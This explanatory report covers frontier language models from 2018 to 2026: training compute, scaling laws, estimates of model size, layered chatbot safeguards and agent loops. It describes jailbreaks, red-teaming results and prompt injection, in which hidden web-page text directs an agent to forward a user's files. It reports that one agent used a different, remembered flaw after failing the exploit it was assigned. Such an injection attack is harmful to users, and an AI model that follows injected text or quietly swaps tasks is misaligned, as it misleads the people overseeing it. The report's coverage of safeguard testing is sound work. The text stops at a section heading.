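# Frontier language models from 2018 to 2026: size, chatbot safeguards and tool-using agents

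## Models, safeguards and agents: basic concepts and a timeline

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, had 117 million adjustable numbers and was of interest mainly to researchers. The strongest models of 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6, write software and operate computers, and outside estimates of model size now run to several trillion adjustable numbers. Over the same period, companies added safeguards against misuse and connected the models to tools, which let them carry out tasks they could previously only describe.

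### How developers build a model

Models work on tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. A tokenizer might cut "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" and replace each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in a list of these numbers and produces more, one at a time. Companies also charge by the token. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

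A language model turns its input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the numbers it multiplies by, and "model size" means the total number of parameters. A single layer that turns 1,000 inputs into 1,000 outputs needs one parameter for each pairing of input and output, or a million in all, and a model has many layers.

Parameters start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the model over enormous amounts of text and compares its predictions with the token that comes next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 2%. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, then moves on to the next token.

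A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. After "How do I boil an egg?" it may well produce three more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training covers everything developers do next. They train the model on example conversations, then reward the better of its answers. This stage also produces refusals and the long written working of reasoning models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

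Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same amount of compute could train a model with half the parameters on twice the text. Later sections discuss scaling laws, which concern which split works better.

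Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation because they use only some of their parameters on each token. For example, a model might have 10 billion shared parameters and 16 "experts" of 5 billion each, with a small router that sends every token to two of the experts. It would have 90 billion parameters in total, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It would need the memory of a 90-billion-parameter model but roughly the arithmetic of a 20-billion-parameter one, so a reported size is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts total or active parameters.

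### One harmful request, layer by layer

Pretraining text includes chemistry textbooks and hacking forums, and a model that can help a student with either subject can also help someone who intends harm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxin more potent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the safeguards that would apply to such a request.

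A fast classifier first checks only the message's topic. A question about eggs gets no further check, but the toxin question falls under biology, so the system passes the conversation to a slower second model. This model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the chatbot's responses with a written list of threats. Anthropic's approach is blunter. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, though most biology and chemistry requests did trigger it, including harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic chose a broad classifier because a narrower one would have taken longer to build and delayed the release.

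Meanwhile, the GPT-6 model itself also receives the request, and post-training has made it likely to refuse. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was slightly more prone to refusing harmless biology questions, and its score for not refusing them fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

A user may find a jailbreak that gets the model to start complying. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers tracks the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) while it generates text. If the pattern resembles those that precede harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the answer. The system then either blocks the rest or resumes sending it.

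The last layer of safeguards applies to the whole account, since one blocked question is weak evidence of misuse. OpenAI gives accounts that cross its risk thresholds a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. It can then switch the account to a stricter refusal setting, restrict what it may use, or ban it. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse spread over several messages. A check that reads one message at a time may miss someone who asks for a dangerous procedure in innocent-looking steps.

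Safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the model, and the developer decides who can use it. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners, is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's equivalent setting for approved security workers, Astra completes 92% of requests for working demonstrations of software flaws, up from 2.4%. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run them without classifiers or account review. Only the trained refusals remain, and further training can remove them.

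### The agent loop

An agent is a model of the same kind, run repeatedly by ordinary software that engineers call a scaffold or harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent that the author helps to build at OpenAI. Take a programmer who types "fix the failing test" about a program that counts the days between two dates:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the programmer's sentence.
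2. The model outputs a tool call: a short, structured request to run the tests.
3. The scaffold runs them and appends the result to the prompt. One test expected 30 days and got 29.
4. The model, run again on the longer prompt, outputs a request to open the file with the date function. The scaffold appends the file's contents.
5. The model outputs an edit that makes the count include the last day. The scaffold applies it, the model requests the tests again, and they pass.
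6. The model outputs a plain message that reports the fix. Since it contains no tool call, the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic says that a quick question takes two or three passes through the loop and a large reorganisation of code takes dozens of tool calls. Anthropic calls one pass a "turn", while Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's request to the final message, so the two companies' turn counts are not comparable.

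Everything the agent reads stays in the prompt, and every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once. When Codex nears that limit, it replaces the history with a summary, which loses some information. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that a summary can omit the reason an earlier fix failed, and introduces an alternative in which the agent keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows.

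The model never executes anything itself, so developers can build safeguards into the scaffold that plain chat lacks. The scaffold can block a command, require the user's approval, or run the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. But Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits.

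### What differs from chat

An agent may delete a folder before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person uses it. OpenAI runs a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent without approving each step beforehand, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

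Agents also read material their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and other people's code. This material goes into the same prompt as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page to forward the user's files. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, a big improvement from 96.23%. But if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an agent that met a hundred of them would follow the injected instructions at least once about 19% of the time. Ordinary web pages are far less hostile than OpenAI's attacking program, but an attacker can plant the same text on many pages.

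Agents can also work for long periods. In one supervised test, Astra worked without expert guidance for 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, then for another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did over a week of largely autonomous genomics research. Few users will follow an agent's work for that long. The 2025 edition of *The AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, places chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 of autonomy and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5, where users have little chance to intervene during a task.

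### Timeline

The sizes below come from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Epoch AI, 2024). No size is given for models with neither a published figure nor an estimate.

| Date | Model or product | Size (parameters) | Safeguards at launch | Tools at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million (disclosed) | None; anyone could download it | None |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion (disclosed) | Access by application | None |
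| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Undisclosed | Refusal training, moderation filter | None |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (outside estimate) | More refusal training, usage monitoring | None; plugins followed within weeks |
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models | Undisclosed | Training to reason about safety rules before answering | None |
| February to April 2025 | Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents | Undisclosed | Permission prompts, sandboxing in Codex | Command line, file editing |
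| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | Classifiers with fallback to Opus 4.8, 30-day data retention | Tool use, several subagents in parallel |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Trained refusal, message and output checks, account review, monitoring of agents | Computer and browser use, coding |

Both 2026 families now have newer versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered Fable 5.1 in September, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

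The timeline's size column is nearly empty for the years when the safeguard and agent columns fill up. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* names GPT-4 as the first OpenAI model with an undisclosed parameter count, though the company's launch post for ChatGPT gave no figure either. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. The missing sizes can't be estimated by assuming that models kept growing after GPT-4. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, from 2024, had only about 200 billion parameters, and allowed that this could be off by a factor of two.

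### Where the evidence comes from

Because developers rarely publish model sizes, outsiders estimate them from price, speed, hardware and test scores, with wide margins of error. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on an Epoch AI database that grades its estimates of size and training compute by confidence. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. A speculative estimate of a trillion parameters therefore has a 90% range of about 32 billion to 31 trillion, which includes the size of GPT-3.

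Most evidence on safeguards comes from red-teaming, in which people and programs try to break them. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, yet the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Whether testers find a jailbreak depends heavily on who they are, how long they search and what access they have. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. They found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block.

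Comparisons between models also need care. On one fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the gap between the two scores is much less informative than Astra's own score. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, which is a decent reason to believe Astra's score.

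Results for agents depend heavily on which tasks the tester picked. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short for models that were improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

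Familiar tasks can also inflate a model's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The newer flaws may be harder, but OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of older flaws inflated the first score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in.

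Many agents come with far less documentation than this. Of the 30 agents in *The AI Agent Index*, 25 had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no third-party testing.

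## Scaling theory: why models grew, shrank and grew again

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more text. Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss each choice will produce. Researchers fit them to many small training runs, then extrapolate to the expensive one. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always 50%, and 2.30 if p were always 10%.

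### Kaplan's law: spend on size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss depended strongly on model size, the amount of text and compute, and fell along a smooth curve as each increased. For a given size, the models' depth and width hardly mattered. With enough text, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

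"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

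This law influenced the size of GPT-3, as Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Two later, larger models, Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), were trained on no more text than GPT-3.

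### Chinchilla's law: grow both equally

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too large for their compute budgets. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three ways. First, they trained each size for four different durations and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many sizes within each. Very small and very large models both did badly, and the lowest point of the loss curve between them gave the best size. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

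The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 means that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training Gopher, which was four times as large. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. This was only one comparison at large scale, but Chinchilla also scored higher on nearly every other test.

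Chinchilla's proportions became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs of training compute. For GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, the rule gives √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120), or about 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

How much better would that have been? Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's formula and got:

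Loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Here D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is for too little text. The table applies the formula to three ways of using GPT-3's compute budget.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
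|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |
| 17 billion | 3.1 trillion | 182 | 0.133 | 0.056 | 2.007 |

The formula describes DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so only the differences between rows mean much. Loss rises slowly as model size moves away from the "optimal" value. A 17-billion-parameter model does about as well as one with GPT-3's proportions, which is ten times larger, so developers can go well below the optimal size and lose very little performance.

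### What later work revised

Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan's result came from timing this decrease for runs of about 130 billion tokens, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Porian and colleagues found that this explained little of the gap. They first reproduced Kaplan's law, with an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, and then made corrections one at a time. Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up at the start of training, which had taken up most of the small models' runs, lowered it to 0.60. Hoffmann's proposed fix lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even without Hoffmann's fix.

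In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy between the two results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they were most of the total in Kaplan's smallest models. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and left out the embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

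The Chinchilla paper's analysis also contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The team later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and the corrected fit gives about 20.

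The exponent of one half has held up well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds it in Chinchilla's data and in the newer Farseer models. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites later estimates closer to 25 and notes that better data may favour larger models. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best model size depends on bytes of text rather than tokens. If 20 tokens per parameter is best for a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, about 16 would be best for one that averages five.

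According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Under Chinchilla's law, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, so it should grow by √5, or about 2.2× a year, and so should the amount of training text. Under Kaplan's law, size would have grown 3.2× a year. Under both laws, the best size rises with the compute budget. Switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's could shrink models once, but it can't explain a longer decline.

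### The cost of use

Neither law includes the compute used to run a model after training. Reading or generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six in training. A model has therefore used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For GPT-3, that point came at 900 billion tokens.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size and amount of training text that reach a given quality with the least training and inference compute combined. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts total compute by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a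 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%. These percentages rest on Chinchilla's original constants and would change with the corrected ones.

Developers call this overtraining, though the extra training is excessive only if the goal is to minimize training compute. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test whether it stops working, and found that a 150-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of going further, so the last row of the table above is probably a bit optimistic.

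In practice, the number of training tokens per parameter rose sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at 1 to 2 tokens per parameter and Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900.

### Why frontier models shrank in 2023 and 2024

Erdil attributes much of the decline in model size to demand. ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than their developers had probably planned for, and the cost of serving them became a major concern. As a result, Meta increased training data rather than model size, training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, which raised training compute 7.5 times.

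Distillation helped the smaller models keep up. A developer first trains a large model, then trains a small one to match it. In the simplest version, the small model learns from text the large one writes. Other versions use the large model's probabilities, which carry more information than the text because they show which other tokens were plausible. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. If so, each company had also trained a larger model, and the size of its product understates the size of its largest model.

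Synthetic data gave developers another way to use compute. They can have a model generate training text instead of collecting it from the web, perhaps having it write at great length and discarding most attempts. Each training token then takes more compute to produce, so total compute rises without any increase in parameters.

Reasoning models increased the computation each parameter adds to an answer. If a model writes ten tokens of working for each token the user sees, it performs 22 operations per parameter for each visible token instead of 2. Speed also matters more, because the user has to wait for the working.

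A small model can also make several attempts with the compute a large model uses for one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built repeated attempts into a scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. Suppose a large model solves a problem 50% of the time and a model a tenth of its size solves it 10% of the time. Ten attempts by the small model use the same compute as one by the large model and have a 65% chance of at least one success. In their fits, the best model under a fixed compute budget per question was much smaller than Chinchilla's law implies.

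This argument has two weaknesses. Someone has to recognise the correct answer among the ten, which is easy for code with tests and hard for an essay. And if the small model's chance is 0.5% rather than 10%, ten attempts include a correct answer only 5% of the time. The experiment used simple tasks and models with under a billion parameters, so it offers little evidence about problems that small models can barely do.

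### The densing law

Small models were also getting better for their size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this as "capability density". They trained a family of small reference models and estimated how its benchmark scores would rise with size. If a 7-billion-parameter model scores as well as a reference model with 14 billion parameters would, its density is 2.

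Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. A later version of the analysis, covering 51 models released up to April 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

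Factors other than better methods could raise measured density. The calculation compares every model with reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density partly because it had more text. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so comparisons with much larger models depend on extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate varies with the benchmarks. They also found that distilled and pruned models usually had lower density than the originals, which casts some doubt on the idea that distillation drove the trend.

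"Densing Law of LLMs" links density to price, which fell 266-fold for GPT-3.5-level output between late 2022 and August 2024. But density that doubles every 3.5 months would explain only about a 52-fold fall over those 20 months. The remaining factor of five must come from something else, such as cheaper chips or thinner margins.

The densing law describes the smallest model that can reach a fixed score. It doesn't imply that the best models will shrink, since developers can use the same improvements to build a better model of the same or larger size.

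The law also seems to apply to skills more than to facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can pack reasoning or grammar into fewer parameters, because these follow general patterns. An obscure university's founding year follows no pattern, so the model has to store it. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments put a model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the date takes up two to five parameters. Li found no improvement over time in how many obscure facts open-weight models of a given size could recall. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reproduced that result, point out that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall. They also call the densing-law paper "very suspect", without giving reasons.

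*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters trained with equal compute. Larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the share of relevant text in the training data. Developers therefore have more reason to build a large model if they want broad knowledge than if they want a coding tool. Web search weakens that reason, because an agent can look up facts instead of recalling them.

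### Why larger models became worthwhile again

Most of the forces that shrank models in 2023 and 2024 have a one-time effect. A developer who moves from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter divides the best model size for a given compute budget by √10, or about 3.2. If the ratio then stays at 200, model size grows 2.2× a year again and returns to its earlier level in about 17 months.

Meanwhile, training compute kept growing. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be optimal only at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A budget that matched GPT-3's in mid-2020 and grew 5× a year would pass that point in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. By Chinchilla's rule, that would raise the optimal model size from 51 billion parameters to about 5 trillion. Training a model of that size would also require about 100 trillion tokens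 of text, so a shortage of good text may limit training before compute does.

Serving a large model also became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so each year a developer can serve a model about 1.5 times as large at the same cost per token.

Mixture-of-experts designs cut the cost further, since only the active parameters add to the arithmetic and a provider can spread the cost of memory over many users at once. The inactive parameters are useful for storing facts. In Li's data, total parameters predicted a model's factual knowledge better than active parameters did. The design predates the recent growth, and the Switch Transformer used it in 2021 with 1.7 trillion parameters. Early research suggested that the benefit of the design faded in very large models, but Hoffmann and colleagues noted that this work had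 held the amount of training text fixed and so may have underestimated the benefit.

Agents made small gains in accuracy more valuable. In an invented example, a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one with 99.5% accuracy finishes 61%. If the first model costs $5 per task, the second costs $20, and each failure costs $100 of a programmer's time, the total expected cost per task is about $68 with the cheaper model and $59 with the more expensive one. For a chat answer that the user can simply ask for again, the cheaper model would clearly be the better choice. Real agents can detect and fix some of their mistakes, which narrows the gap between the two models.

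Erdil gives a related reason to expect larger models to do well at long tasks. Small models may lose track of long contexts or miss complex patterns, so extra thinking helps them less. But he estimates that a provider could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens, 60 times the launch price of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a customer might as well hire a person. He speculates that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that thinks for longer.

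### What developers have said

Developers have confirmed parts of this account. Sardana and colleagues report that Meta's researchers cited cheaper serving as a motive for the original LLaMA models. Hoffmann and colleagues, who were developers themselves, listed lower running costs among Chinchilla's advantages. Kaplan and colleagues had already written in 2020 that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was optimal under Kaplan's scaling law.

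OpenAI's public remarks were more general. In April 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had hit a dead end. The Decoder, which reported the comparison, also noted his later view that there was enough data for the next generation of models but that further progress would need better data and more efficient learning. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also called limited training data a key constraint. Neither man gave a parameter count or said that OpenAI had made its models smaller to reduce serving costs. The argument that larger models became worthwhile again depends even more on outsiders' calculations.

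## Disclosures and outside estimates: how large frontier models are

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. Most frontier companies keep their models' parameter counts private, so outsiders have to infer them from how the models behave and what they cost.

### Published sizes

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | all |
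| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 175 billion | all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

OpenAI stopped disclosing sizes with GPT-4. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion for that model, which Erdil uses, comes from outside the company.

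The largest disclosed sizes now come from Chinese developers. Moonshot AI described its first trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025) and a year later announced Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called K3 the world's largest open-weight model. According to Kimi's launch post (2026), Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

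Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but needs about 40% less arithmetic per token, assuming two operations for each parameter used. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts and so uses 104 billion parameters. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token.

From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, total size rose 4.2-fold in 18 months, or about 2.6× a year. Active parameters rose about 2.0× a year. Chinchilla's law, combined with training compute that grows 5× a year, predicts growth of 2.2× a year. Two models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, but the increase fits the argument that models would start growing again once the one-time savings had run out.

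K3 also performed close to the best closed models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), it ranks above Claude Opus 4.8 on the GDPval-AA v2 benchmark and second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style work by agents. So 2.8 trillion parameters were enough to get near the frontier in mid-2026. Fable 5 could be much smaller or larger, because developers differ in how much ability they get out of each parameter.

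### Estimates from speed and price

Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size at about 200 billion parameters from its output speed and price, both of which any customer can observe. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, which takes longer for a bigger model. Splitting the model across more chips speeds this up but costs more, so a model that is both fast and cheap is probably small.

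In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour. At that rate, a chip has to produce about 83 tokens per second, summed over all its users, to break even on a price of $10 per million. If OpenAI charged twice its costs, the chip would have to produce 167. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was around an eighth of GPT-4's size.

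Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15. A very well optimised GPT-4 might have matched that speed and price while only breaking even. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, concluded that Sonnet must be considerably smaller than GPT-4, and guessed 400 billion parameters.

The method depends on a profit margin that outsiders don't know. It also assumes that the hidden model has the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4. A sparser model could have more total parameters and still run at the same speed.

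Kimi K3 shows that estimating a model's size from an old price-to-size ratio can give a badly wrong answer. Its published price is $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* lists its speed as about 33 tokens per second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same price in 2024, but K3 has seven times the parameters that Erdil guessed for Sonnet. Cheaper chips, sparser designs and thinner margins could each explain part of the difference, and anyone using this method in 2026 would need current assumptions about all three.

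### Estimates from factual recall

Because a model has to store arbitrary facts, Li measures how many it knows and infers how many parameters it needs to hold them.

Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal. A tier 4 question asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field, together with a paper, colleague or institution. Six reference models of increasing size determine the tiers. For example, a question goes into tier 3 if a 32-billion-parameter model gets it right and a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't. Questions that all six get wrong go into tier 7.

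Li then gave the test to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.910, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Li estimated the size of each closed model by measuring its accuracy and reading the corresponding size off the line.

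GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, or 2.1 points less, so the ratio of their estimated sizes is:

10^(−2.1/15.9) = 10^(−0.132) ≈ 0.74

Fable 5 is therefore estimated at 0.74 × 4.7 trillion, or about 3.5 trillion parameters. Li's test had 1,311 questions after ambiguous ones were removed, so the difference of 1.2 trillion parameters depends on about 28 answers, or 2.1% of the total.

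To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of 3. Some were much further off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

Li's 90% band extends from about 3.2 times below each estimate to 3.2 times above it, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Fable 5. The bands overlap so much that it is uncertain which model is larger.

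Even these bands are probably too narrow, because the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the largest model in the calibration. Only three of the calibration models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Kimi K2, have a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3 came out too late for Li's calibration but would be a good test of it.

Reasoning also raised accuracy, by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models that Li tested with and without it. But it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 17.3 points, which on Li's line looks like a twelvefold increase in size, even though the model has 1.6 trillion parameters either way.

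### The dispute over Li's first version

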